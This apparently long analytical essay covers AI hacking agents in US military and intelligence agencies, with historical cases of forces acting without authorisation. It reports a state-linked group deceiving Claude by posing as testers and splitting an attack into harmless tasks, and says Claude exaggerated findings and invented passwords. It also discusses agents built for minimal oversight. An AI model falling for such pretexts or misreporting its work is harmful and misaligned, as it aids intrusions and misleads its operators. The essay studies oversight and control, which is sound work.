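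On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for companies with suspected ties to hostile states, according to Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026). The judges split 2-1, and on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's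 speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

### The factions

Anthropic and at least three factions inside the government had a stake in the dispute. The last two columns of the table are partly inference, because officials seldom say what they fear losing.

| Who | What they wanted | What they stood to gain | What they stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegseth and his aides, including Michael | Anthropic out of every military system | Suppliers who would not set conditions on military use | The strongest hacking model, or the credibility of the ban if exceptions multiplied |
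| Senior NSA officials | To keep Mythos | A faster way to find flaws in American and foreign networks | That advantage, and some of Hegseth's goodwill |
| Officials elsewhere who wanted the fight to end | Access for their own departments | Better defences, and a working relationship with a leading AI company | Cover, if they used a blacklisted company's product and something went wrong |
| Anthropic | Government business on its own two conditions | Influence over how the military uses AI | Military contracts, and customers who sell to the Pentagon |

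When a reporter asked in May whether Anthropic could do anything to regain the department's favour, Michael answered, "not at the Department of War". This fits poorly with the idea that officials' views depend on their jobs, since an under secretary for research and engineering might be expected to want the best technology available, whoever makes it. The row between Hegseth and Amodei probably explains his answer better than his job does.

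### ECHOTRIBBLE

The NSA adapted a general-purpose commercial model, while Army Cyber Command, which runs the Army's defensive and offensive cyber operations, wants a contractor to build it an AI system for hacking. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) revealed details of the project, called ECHOTRIBBLE, from documents The Intercept had obtained. In a question-and-answer document for contractors, Army Cyber Command described it as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. The command's definition of "neutralizing" a target included shutting a threat down, permanently or temporarily, and deleting it from the machine.

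*US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an example from the Army's public slides for a vendors' event in June. The software starts on one laptop, finds the other devices on the same network, and makes separate copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows 11 PC. According to *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of Biddle's article, the software would move from device to device until it found its target, then effectively destroy itself once it had finished. The Army would set some "predefined triggers" for what to attack and where.

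This fits the definition of an AI hacking agent more closely than anything known about the NSA's use of Mythos. The tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", according to the web page for one of the project's events, and must work in "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to outside networks. An agent inside such a system may have no way to ask for instructions, which helps explain the requirement for minimal oversight. On other networks, closer supervision would make the tool easier to detect, because each message to its operators gives defenders a chance to notice it.

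Computer worms already spread without supervision. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and infected many computers far from its target. Most of those computers came to little harm because the worm attacked only a particular arrangement of industrial controllers. The Army's triggers might work in a similar way. But people wrote Stuxnet's methods in advance, whereas an AI agent could choose its own route and write new code along the way.

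Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, told The Intercept he worried about how an agent would reach its target: "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" He gave the example of an agent that goes after an enemy command system hidden in an American water utility and knocks out the utility as well. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, called a mandate to neutralize threats "incredibly dangerous". Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions about safeguards, according to Bot Mutiny.

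The officials who write requirements for vendors settle these matters first. The Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons excludes cyber capabilities, so it would not catch a bad requirement, but whoever approves an operation could still refuse to use the tool.

Army Cyber Command handles its defensive agents much more cautiously, at least by its commander's account. Its Task Force Lexington, which started in April with about a dozen people under a colonel, trains agents for jobs such as network analysis. The agents work in an isolated test environment, and humans check and retrain them before letting them into the Army's own network. In August the commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that humans were still responsible for all the risk, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*. In October he said that none of the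 agents had strayed, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). He also wants to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time".

This may not be a contradiction, since ECHOTRIBBLE is still a plan and Lexington's agents are already on a live network. But an agent that has to work out of reach inside an enemy's network can't go through the same cycle of checking and correction there. The Army would have to do all the checking and correcting beforehand, on test networks that may be quite different from the enemy's.

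Companies sent in 65 white papers for the project. Five companies presented their ideas in early October, and the assessment team chose one on October 8. The Army's partner organisation has not named it. The June slides scheduled the prototype for around November 23, about six months after the start of work. The chosen company did not yet have a contract in October, so the prototype is probably late.

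### Cyber Command's budget and an overdue strategy

US Cyber Command, which directs the military's cyber operations and shares a base and resources with the NSA at Fort Meade, asked for $5 million for "AI for Cyber Operations" in the 2026 fiscal year. For 2027 it asked for $138 million, according to Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*. The new request is more than 27 times the previous one, which was very small, and about one four-hundredth of the $54.6 billion that the Pentagon wanted for its autonomous warfare group. Cyber Command may have other AI money in classified budgets or under other names.

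The command said its operators needed AI to process large volumes of data, spot malicious activity and respond to threats faster than people can. Most of that sounds like defence, though "respond to threats" could include an attack.

Coordination was also a problem. Matishak found that current and former officials could not identify where Cyber Command's AI work was centred, while the NSA had set up an AI Security Center in 2023. "Everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing", said one command official, who was not authorised to speak publicly. Other unnamed sources wanted Ronzelle Green, whom the command appointed as its AI chief in September, to bring the projects together. Green came from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over most of Maven.

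The Pentagon's new cyber strategy, its first since 2023, was supposed to guide these efforts. Katie Sutton, the assistant secretary for cyber policy, had told Congress about it in April. In June she promised a "very clear and specific vision" for AI in the cyber force and a new operational partnership with industry, Breaking Defense reported. The White House had published a seven-page national strategy in March and promised not to "tinker at the edges" of cyber threats, according to Washington Technology's *Trump's new cyber strategy details more offensive response to cyber threats* (2026). Sutton's office had to turn that strategy into military priorities.

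On September 2, three unnamed people expected the Pentagon to publish its cyber strategy the following week, according to Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026). It does not seem to have appeared by early December, so its contents are known only from previews. Officials wanted to routinely plan cyber attacks alongside air strikes and give regional commanders more cyber options. Cyber Command, the Pentagon's chief information officer and its AI office would have to coordinate on AI. A job advertisement from the contractor Parsons mentioned an action plan with about nine initiatives and 34 lines of effort.

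Sutton told a conference on September 22 that commanders' demand for cyber operations "far exceeds the supply we have" (Otto 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). Sutton is in a good position to know, but Sutton's office would also benefit most from a larger supply. The evidence that such operations work well is mixed. President Trump attributed power cuts during the American operation in Venezuela to a cyberattack, but experts told CyberScoop that the visible physical attacks alone could explain them.

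In August the administration moved to let vetted American companies carry out approved hacking operations against foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. Defense One pointed out that the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments would need to divide responsibility and avoid interfering with one another. Checking operations for conflicts was already slow when nearly all the hackers worked for the government. AI agents that can run many intrusions at once would give officials more operations to check.

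### How much did agency interest matter?

Fear of foreign rivals is enough to explain why American agencies wanted AI for hacking. Chinese hackers had broken into American power grids, water systems and communications networks during the Biden administration, and American experts put China six months or less behind in the most advanced models. Any government in that position would want to find flaws faster, even if its agencies were not rivals. The timing of Cyber Command's budget request supports this explanation a little less well. Staff usually prepare such requests months in advance, so the increase was probably under way before Anthropic announced Mythos, and may owe more to the Pentagon's general push for AI than to any one threat.

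The ban on Anthropic is harder to explain this way, since it denied the military a tool it wanted against China. Agency rivalry does not explain the ban well either, because the fight was mainly between the government and a supplier. A unified government might accept a temporary loss to stop companies from setting conditions, while exempting the agency that needed the product most. This would explain the NSA's exemption fairly well, and it fits Hegseth's success in removing Anthropic from other military systems. That success also supports Krasner's view that agencies obey when someone at the top insists.

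The unified explanation fits the events of June less well, because a government that had deliberately preserved the NSA's access would not have cut off part of it a few weeks later through an order about foreigners. If the export-control order did cause the cutoff, officials using one channel probably undid what officials using another had arranged. They may have been in conflict, or just coordinated poorly while wanting the same thing. The Air Force's reversal is weaker evidence against the unified explanation, because the case was still in court and any careful lawyer might have advised a pause.

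Agency interest seems to matter most for who kept access and on what terms. The NSA's leaders had a strong operational argument for keeping Anthropic's tools, but so did other users, and Maven lost access during a war with Iran. The NSA may have fared better because it lacked a good substitute for Mythos, or because it has influence as an intelligence agency that does not answer to Hegseth alone. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right, but the NSA's response when another company offers a model as good at hacking would be one sign. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in late August that the agency wanted access to "all the models" and was talking to leading developers.

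The overlap between projects is the weakest evidence of rivalry. Army Cyber Command is buying its own agent, the NSA uses Mythos, and Cyber Command's units are building their own, but these agencies may need different tools. The Army may want to disable a target, while the NSA often prefers to keep collecting intelligence from it. There are also signs of cooperation, since an Air Force cyber squadron attended the ECHOTRIBBLE event in June and Task Force Lexington shares its tools with other military cyber organisations. Officials have complained that nobody is in charge of the AI projects, but none has said publicly that one unit tried to block another's agent.

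## Cases of armed forces acting without authorisation

The NSA probably had permission to keep using Mythos in 2026. Armed forces have sometimes gone much further and bombed or invaded without their government's approval, or with approval that the government later denied giving. These cases help show when an agency with autonomous offensive AI might act on its own.

Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2005) sets out the main modern theory of the problem. It treats civilian leaders as a principal, who gives instructions, and the military as an agent, who is supposed to carry them out. Leaders want armed forces strong enough to do whatever they ask and obedient enough to do only that, according to Air University's *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security*. Samuel Huntington had thought that civilians could get both by leaving officers alone to run their profession. Feaver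 replied that by many of Huntington's own indicators, American civilians had not done this during the Cold War, according to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*. In Feaver's theory, obedience depends on whether officers expect civilians to catch and punish them for disobeying. He calls doing what civilians want "working" and doing anything else "shirking", which includes delays and leaks as well as open defiance.

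### When disobedience pays

In the simplest form of the model, an agency departs from its instructions when its expected gain is larger than the chance of detection times the penalty. Suppose the gain is 3 and the penalty 10, in whatever units the officers care about. If they have a 0.5 chance of being caught, the expected penalty is 5 and they obey. If the chance is 0.2, the expected penalty is 2 and they go ahead. The threshold is a chance of 0.3. Leaders can raise the chance by monitoring more closely, but they tend to monitor less where it takes more money and attention.

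Leaders who catch an officer may still decide not to punish him. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compared two American generals who they thought had clearly been insubordinate. President Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War. Colin Powell, who helped to defeat President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly, kept his post. Adding the chance of punishment to the sum changes the results a good deal:

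| Chance of detection | Chance of punishment if caught | Expected penalty | With a gain of 3, the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | obeys |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2 | departs |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | departs |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | departs |

Nobody can measure the gain in advance, and many officers would obey out of duty whatever the odds. An analyst who chooses the numbers afterwards can explain any outcome. Robert Art made much the same complaint about bureaucratic politics. The model also assumes that one principal has given a clear instruction.

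### Mukden, 1931

Japan's Kwantung Army guarded a railway and a leased territory in Manchuria, in north-eastern China. The foreign minister, Kijuro Shidehara, wanted good relations with China, but many army officers wanted to seize Manchuria. On the night of September 18, 1931, Kwantung Army officers blew up a short stretch of the railway near Mukden. By the Japanese account, a train crossed the damaged rail soon afterwards and arrived on time. The officers blamed Chinese soldiers, attacked their barracks and took the city.

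The Tokyo war crimes tribunal, formally the International Military Tribunal for the Far East, described the plot in the chapter of its judgment on *Japanese Aggression Against China*. Shidehara had heard rumours of the plot and protested to the war minister, Jiro Minami, who sent General Tatekawa of the General Staff to stop it. Tatekawa reached Mukden on the afternoon of the 18th. Colonel Itagaki, the chief plotter in Manchuria, dined with him, put off serious talk until the next day, and left to oversee the attack. Tatekawa later told a friend he had no wish to interfere. He listened to the firing from an inn, where geisha entertained him, and then went to bed. The tribunal concluded that Tatekawa had led the plot in Tokyo.

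The cabinet met the next morning and decided not to let the fighting spread. Minami kept assuring Prime Minister Wakatsuki that each advance was the last. Wakatsuki recalled that Minami would draw a line on a map and say the army would not cross it, and that the army ignored the line almost daily. A force of 4,000 troops crossed from Korea into Manchuria on September 21 without the emperor's sanction, which the regulations required. The cabinet agreed the next day to pay for the move, and the emperor sanctioned it later. Wakatsuki's government soon fell. Japan recognised the army's puppet state, Manchukuo, in 1932 and left the League of Nations in 1933, according to the National Diet Library's *Manchurian Incident of 1931*.

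In the model's terms, the chance of detection was close to 1 and the chance of punishment close to 0. The officers had good reason to expect that they would not be punished. In 1928 a Kwantung Army colonel had arranged the murder of Chang Tso-lin, the warlord who ruled Manchuria. Prime Minister Giichi Tanaka got the emperor's permission to court-martial those responsible, but the army objected that a trial would expose military secrets. Tanaka's government resigned in 1929, partly because of the resulting hostility.

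The Kwantung Army had support in Tokyo, so it is misleading to describe it as a rogue force defying the capital. The plotters were a faction that included General Staff officers, and Minami admitted after the war that he had favoured the army's action. The tribunal was trying Japan's leaders for conspiracy, so it may have overstated how well the plotters in Tokyo and Manchuria coordinated. But the army's leaders clearly did very little to stop the advance, and the cabinet paid for part of it.

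### General Lavelle's air strikes, 1971–72

In 1971 American rules of engagement allowed aircraft to bomb North Vietnam only in narrow circumstances. Fighters escorting reconnaissance flights could attack a missile site or anti-aircraft gun in the south of North Vietnam if it fired at American aircraft or was "activated against" them, meaning that its radar had locked on to them. General John Lavelle took command of the Seventh Air Force in Saigon that July. The Air Force's inspector general later found that he had ordered 28 missions that broke these rules, and that his orders had led airmen to file false reports.

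Lonnie Franks, an intelligence sergeant at an air base in Thailand, exposed the missions by writing to his senator. He alleged that pilots were reporting enemy fire when there had been none. General John Ryan, the Air Force chief of staff, relieved Lavelle, who retired. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted 14 to 2 to keep him at the two-star rank of major general.

Later evidence has badly damaged the story that Lavelle took a gamble and lost. Clodfelter (2026) argues in *Examining the Lavelle Affair 54 Years Later* that Lavelle neither broke the rules nor falsified reports. In late 1971 the North Vietnamese linked their radars, so missile crews could switch on their own sets for only an instant, giving pilots almost no warning. Lavelle concluded that any American aircraft over the North was always "activated against". His superior in Saigon, General Creighton Abrams, described the danger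 in a message to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and to Ryan. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, had told Lavelle in November to make full use of his authority. Laird confirmed in 2007 that he had authorised Lavelle to apply the rules "liberally", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Decades-long push for a general's exoneration gains new urgency* (2010).

*Lavelle, Nixon, and the White House Tapes*, by Aloysius and Patrick Casey in Air & Space Forces Magazine, draws on President Nixon's secret recordings. On February 3, 1972, Nixon told the ambassador to South Vietnam that Abrams "can hit SAM [surface-to-air missile] sites, period", and added, "Do it, but don't say it." In June, after Lavelle's removal, Nixon called the affair "a bad rap for him". Henry Kissinger advised making a virtue of necessity, and within weeks Nixon told reporters that Lavelle had exceeded his authority.

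The tapes do not settle whether all the disputed raids were authorised. The raids began in November 1971, almost three months before that conversation, though by Clodfelter's count about 70 per cent of them came after the White House started to receive accurate daily summaries in February. The case that the earlier raids were authorised rests more on private conversations, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs denied part of what Lavelle remembered. After a January raid on a radar site, which was not among the 28, the Joint Chiefs told Abrams that it had broken the rules and that he should not repeat it.

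Official judgments of Lavelle have also conflicted. An Air Force board found that he had enough authority for the raids, and President Obama asked the Senate to restore his four-star rank. The Senate committee refused in 2010. A panel led by William Webster, a former FBI director, declined to call his service in Vietnam honourable. Congress then raised him to three stars in the defence act for 2025. Clodfelter, who wants the fourth star restored, objects that neither the committee nor the panel examined documents that stayed secret until late 2015.

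The false reports began after a raid in January 1972, when the crew radioed that the enemy had not reacted and Lavelle said that they could not report that. He testified that he meant they should report the enemy's radar. The form listed four kinds of enemy reaction, none of them radar, so analysts chose anti-aircraft fire. Accurate accounts still went to Lavelle and, from February, to Nixon, but not to Congress or the public.

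Lavelle's case fits the model poorly because he had several principals who wanted different things. He could satisfy Nixon only by helping to keep the bombing secret from Congress, which the Constitution also puts in charge of the armed forces. The president, rather than Lavelle, may have been the one shirking.

### Kargil, 1999

In February 1999 the prime ministers of India and Pakistan met in Lahore to improve relations. That spring Pakistani troops secretly occupied heights near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. The nearest thing to an order came in March, when Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif approved a plan to "upgrade the freedom movement" there. *The making of the Kargil disaster*, an extract from the journalist Nasim Zehra's book on the operation, reconstructs what came next. The book draws on scores of interviews.

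The generals briefed Sharif on May 17, after the troops were in place. Their maps had symbols but no text and did not clearly mark the Line of Control, and nobody mentioned that Pakistani troops had crossed it. The army chief, Pervez Musharraf, guaranteed success, and another general told Sharif that he would go down in history as the prime minister who resolved Kashmir. That evening the defence secretary, a retired general who had understood the maps, told Sharif what the army had done, and Sharif seemed surprised.

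The next day Sharif asked Musharraf on whose authority he had crossed the line. "On my own responsibility", Musharraf replied, and offered to withdraw the troops if Sharif ordered it. Sharif chose to support the army. By then he could hardly do otherwise without admitting to the world that he did not control it, though Zehra thinks the idea of liberating Kashmir also attracted him.

According to The Wire's *The Heights of Folly*, the planners had kept the operation from the air force, the navy and even the military's own intelligence agencies. Secrecy lowered the risk of a leak, but it also kept anyone outside a small group from checking the plan. Senior air and naval officers complained on May 23 that any defence against Indian retaliation needed all three services. India fought back much harder than the planners had assumed, and Pakistan withdrew under international pressure. In October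 the army overthrew Sharif. Ahmed's *The Kargil Clique* describes the coup as Musharraf's way of avoiding punishment, which suggests that the threat of punishment does little to restrain an army that can overthrow its government.

Musharraf disputed that he had acted alone. According to the encyclopedia article *Kargil War*, he said Sharif was briefed 15 days before India's prime minister travelled to Lahore. Zehra found nothing in the exchanges on May 17 to suggest that Sharif already knew. But her witnesses had reasons to distance themselves from a disaster, and she reports that most people in the room, including some later critics, expected the operation to succeed. Even on her account, Sharif knew about the operation from May 18 and went along with it.

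### What autonomous offensive AI could change

The most obvious effect of AI could be to reduce the number of people who know about an operation. Suppose that each of them has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, with twenty people and about 19 per cent with four. A commander who would gain 3 from the operation and certainly lose 10 if it were reported would obey if seven or more people had to know and go ahead if fewer did. These numbers are invented, and members of a close-knit unit may all keep quiet, but Lavelle's bombing needed pilots, planners and clerks, and a letter from one of them was enough to expose it.

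People can also refuse, or get in the way without meaning to. After the murder in 1928, plotters tried to get an order sending the whole Kwantung Army into action, but a staff officer who apparently did not know of the plot prevented it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems in control of dangerous weapons can leave room for this sort of disobedience. Software could check an order against fixed limits, but only those that somebody thought of beforehand.

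The gain from acting without authorisation may also change, since a commander who sends machines does not risk his own troops. It is unclear how much this matters, and RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) describes the effect of unmanned weapons on leaders' readiness to use force as still uncertain.

Speed makes it easier for armed forces to present their government with a fait accompli. Sharif could have ordered his troops home, whereas an AI hacking agent might finish its work before any minister heard about it. But Wakatsuki's cabinet learned of the attack within hours, had weeks to act, and still failed to stop the army, so more time helps leaders only if the army is willing to obey them.

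Denial would probably become easier too. According to Dawn, Pakistan at first said that the men at Kargil were mujahideen, irregular fighters, but could not keep this up for long. An intrusion into a computer network leaves no soldiers to capture. A commander could also blame the machine. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that opaque AI decisions can obscure who is accountable. This would matter in court. After the Lavelle affair, the Pentagon's general counsel said that a charge of falsifying records required proof of a specific intent to deceive. It might be just as hard to prove that a commander meant an autonomous weapon to cross a border and had not just set its limits carelessly.

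A commander who blames an autonomous weapon for an unauthorised attack would sometimes be telling the truth, because the weapon is also an agent in principal-agent theory. Walton College's *Autonomy Without Alignment Is Fragility* applies the theory to supply under fire, with the Army as the principal of autonomous platforms that it cannot fully monitor. The threat of punishment does not deter a drone as it does an officer, so designers have to control it through training, testing and built-in limits.

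Machine records, however, could make unauthorised action easier to detect. A weapon could log its orders, its position and its reasons for choosing a target, so detection would not depend on a sergeant having the courage to report. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes that staff should be able to see which model, version, data and rules produced each output. This would make detection considerably more likely if somebody outside the unit kept the records. The Air Force kept two sets of mission reports for its secret bombing of Cambodia in 1969 and 1970, and software could do the same quite easily. The people who design a log also decide what it can record, and the form Lavelle's analysts used had no box for radar.

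Central control of software could go further and prevent the act. If a weapon accepted only limits that headquarters had signed, a local commander could not send it across a border. But armed forces want autonomous weapons partly for places where the enemy jams radio links, and there headquarters could not change the weapon's orders after launch. Central control also gives much more power to whoever is at the centre. It might have stopped Itagaki in Mukden, but not Tatekawa and Minami in Tokyo.

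### The locks on nuclear weapons

The United States has tried to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons with technical locks, and the Air Force and its critics still dispute the results. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them, according to the archive summary in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*. The locks, called permissive action links, kept a weapon from working until someone entered the right code. The Joint Chiefs had argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness.

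The Minuteman missiles, based in silos in the United States, used a different system. They would accept a launch command only after a panel in the underground launch centre sent an eight-digit code. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Bruce Blair (2004), a former launch officer, wrote that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set the code to eight zeros. He described asking Robert McNamara, the defense secretary for most of the 1960s, about the locks. McNamara had believed all along that they were in force. On Blair's account, the command worried more about a delayed launch than an unauthorised one.

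The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair (2015) disputes this, citing the 1973 manual, which instructed crews to keep the switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions". A step for inserting an unlock code first appeared in the manual of March 1978. Blair seems to have the stronger argument, because even if a nuclear launch falls outside "normal conditions", the earlier launch checklist had no step for entering a different code.

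It is less clear that Strategic Air Command disobeyed anyone. Kennedy's order covered weapons with NATO commands, and Blair accused the Air Force of violating the order's spirit. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that Blair had confused permissive action links, which are part of the weapon, with the separate systems that control the use of a missile. If Bellovin is right, the panel Blair described was not one of the locks Kennedy ordered, and the command may have complied with the order while leaving McNamara with a false belief about its missiles. Without a document showing what McNamara told the command to do about Minuteman, the facts fit either deception or a misunderstanding that suited the Air Force.

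The reason for the change in 1977 is better documented. Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by having fewer missile crews, so the remaining crews would be on duty more often. It therefore decided to let one of the two officers in a launch centre sleep, which Blair says they were already doing against the rules. According to the command's own history for 1977, it first had to take the code out of the launch centre, so that an officer who was awake alone could not launch. Crews would now receive the code with the launch order. The lock thus began to prevent unauthorised launches about fifteen years after the first missiles went on alert.

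McNamara apparently went some forty years without learning what the code was. Today the NSA and Strategic Command supply the codes, according to Air Force Global Strike Command, so a launch crew cannot choose its own. Limits on autonomous weapons will also be settings, such as a boundary on a map or a list of permitted targets, and a unit in a hurry could leave them as wide as the software allows. Like McNamara, a defense secretary who approved the limits would not find out unless someone outside the unit controlled the settings and checked which ones were loaded on the weapons.

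## Rival agencies in China, Russia, Ukraine and Britain

Allison, Halperin and most of their critics studied Washington, where agencies can appeal to Congress, officials leak to reporters, and an inquiry like the 9/11 Commission may eventually publish internal memos. An official in Beijing or Moscow who took a quarrel outside the government could go to prison. Rivalry there is harder to see, though it need not be weaker. It may also have a different origin, because some rulers create overlapping agencies on purpose, while American presidents mostly inherit them and complain about them.

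### Overlap as protection against coups

A ruler who depends on one strong army can be overthrown by it, as Nawaz Sharif was in 1999. Scholars use the term "coup-proofing" for the precautions rulers take against this. Quinlivan's *Coup-proofing* examined Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, whose regimes relied on people with special loyalties to them, built militaries parallel to the regular one, set up internal security agencies, and funded these bodies well.

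The political scientist Erica De Bruin studied one of these methods, counterbalancing, in which a ruler keeps presidential guards, militarised police or other armed forces outside military command. According to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), a summary of her book, coups against such rulers are less likely to succeed, but resentful officers may attempt more of them, and a failed attempt is more likely to become a civil war. Counterbalancing works mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist a coup, according to a Hamilton College account of an earlier article of hers, which drew on data from many countries and 16 case studies.

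A ruler with these worries would not want one command to control every autonomous weapon, even if that were more efficient, and would probably create duplicate drone units with separate chains of command. Autonomous weapons also weaken the mechanism De Bruin describes, because drones follow whoever controls their software and cannot choose a side as the soldiers in a guards regiment can.

Coup-proofing probably explains palace guards better than hacking units, because an agency that breaks into foreign networks can do little to stop an armed coup. Governments also keep several agencies for ordinary reasons, such as history and the different jobs the agencies do.

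### China's hackers and their contractors

Both the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and the Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence service, carry out hacking. By 2022 the ministry ran most of China's global cyber espionage, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022). It exploited software flaws that people had reported to the government, and it often hired contractors. Kozy (2022) testified to the same commission that the ministry and the PLA had similarities but separate roles.

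In 2024 somebody leaked the internal files of I-Soon, one of these contractors. In the chat logs, its hackers offered stolen data and complained about their pay. SentinelOne's *China's Hacking Ecosystem* treats this as evidence of a competitive market driven by what government agencies want. The Jamestown Foundation's *Foreign Intelligence Hackers and Their Place in the PRC Intelligence Community* describes a division of labour in which contractors take on tasks that might seem low-level. This arrangement makes hacking cheap and quick to expand, but it weakens control, because hackers who offer officials data they did not order are choosing the targets themselves.

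The PLA has reorganised its hackers twice. In December 2015 Xi Jinping created the Strategic Support Force, which also included space and electronic warfare units. CSIS's *Force Design for the Twenty-First Century Fight* recounts how it brought together cyber units from separate parts of the PLA. In April 2024 Xi replaced it with separate forces for cyberspace, space and information networks. These report directly to the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces and that Xi chairs. The Strategist's *'Four services and four arms' lifts CCP control over information warfare* (2024) interpreted the change as strengthening party control.

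Wuthnow (2025), in *A New Step in China's Military Reform*, thinks the merged force had become "a bureaucratic nuisance". Its cyber and space staff kept doing the same work in the same places with little coordination, and the extra headquarters made it harder for Xi to see what was happening in sensitive programmes. For example, its leaders may not have told Xi enough about the balloon that the United States shot down in February 2023. The Jamestown Foundation's *Planned Obsolescence* argues that the force was probably a temporary home for units that were not ready to stand alone. Wuthnow replies that the PLA had never built a major headquarters as a stopgap, and that its logistics troops managed without a parent force of this kind. Wuthnow's case seems stronger, but the PLA never explained why it dissolved the force.

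Abolishing the headquarters left more coordination to the commission, which Xi chairs only part-time. Wuthnow warned that the new forces could become smaller fiefdoms unless the Joint Staff Department managed them well. The purge that began in 2023 with the defence minister and leaders of the missile force has since gone further. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, a vice chairman of the commission, and eight other senior officers. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, who ran the Joint Staff Department. That left only Xi and one other member on a commission that had seven in 2022.

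Xi can remove the army's top generals, so the army does not set its own policy. This supports Krasner's view of strong leaders. But officers who fear an investigation may be slower to report a failed test or to sign for an unproven weapon.

### An AI hacking agent with human approvals

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into the networks of about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group as Chinese and state-sponsored.

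The operators told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, including finding flaws, writing code to exploit them and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and gave approval before Claude exploited a flaw, used stolen passwords to move deeper into a network, or took data out. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords, so the operators had to check its results.

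This fits the definition of an AI hacking agent, and it shows that a state's hackers can use one while humans still approve some steps. It is much weaker evidence of which part of the state they worked for. Anthropic named no agency and did not publish its grounds for blaming China. The group relied on a foreign commercial product and mostly free tools, as a contractor might, but a ministry could do the same to hide its own methods. The group also appears to have passed some of its access to other teams, which fits the division of labour the Jamestown Foundation described.

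### What Hu Jintao knew

On January 11, 2007, the PLA destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite with a missile, and the government said nothing for days. On January 11, 2011, China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, made a test flight hours before Robert Gates, the American defense secretary, met President Hu Jintao in Beijing. Both episodes raised suspicions that the armed forces had acted without telling their civilian leaders.

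China's foreign ministry almost certainly did not know beforehand about the 2007 anti-satellite test. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2007) thought that Hu might have been the only leader outside the military units involved who knew, and that even he might not have heard about each test. Chinese scholars told American diplomats that Hu must have known, according to the U.S. Embassy Beijing's *Chinese Scholars Comment on Anti-Satellite Test* (2007), but they were speculating, since none of them had known beforehand. One suggested that the PLA had presented the test in such technical terms that its effect abroad did not stand out.

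That suggestion matches what the researchers Jeffrey Lewis and Gregory Kulacki heard from Chinese specialists. *A Different View of China's ASAT Test* (2007), which they wrote with Hitchens, describes a project driven by engineers and a bureaucracy that failed to predict the reaction. Officials had probably heard that the debris would raise the risk of damage to another satellite by about 1 per cent, which may not sound like much to an engineer. The New York Times reported that the United States had detected two earlier tests of the system and kept quiet, so Beijing also had some reason to expect little protest.

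In 2011 the Los Angeles Times reported the J-20's flight under the headline *Military tests China stealth fighter without telling leaders*. Pentagon officials said that Hu seemed unaware of the flight when Gates asked about it. But two days later Gates complained only of a "disconnect" and said there was "no doubt" that Hu controlled the military, according to the newspaper's *Gates confident of China leader's control over military* (2011). Radio Free Asia's *China's Fighter Jet Triggers Power Play* quotes a former American official who doubted the "rogue PLA narrative". Sinocism's *Hu Knew About The J-20 Test Flight?* points out that Hu had honoured a jet-engine designer five days before the flight and must have known about the aircraft, if not the date. Hu may also have been avoiding an awkward question.

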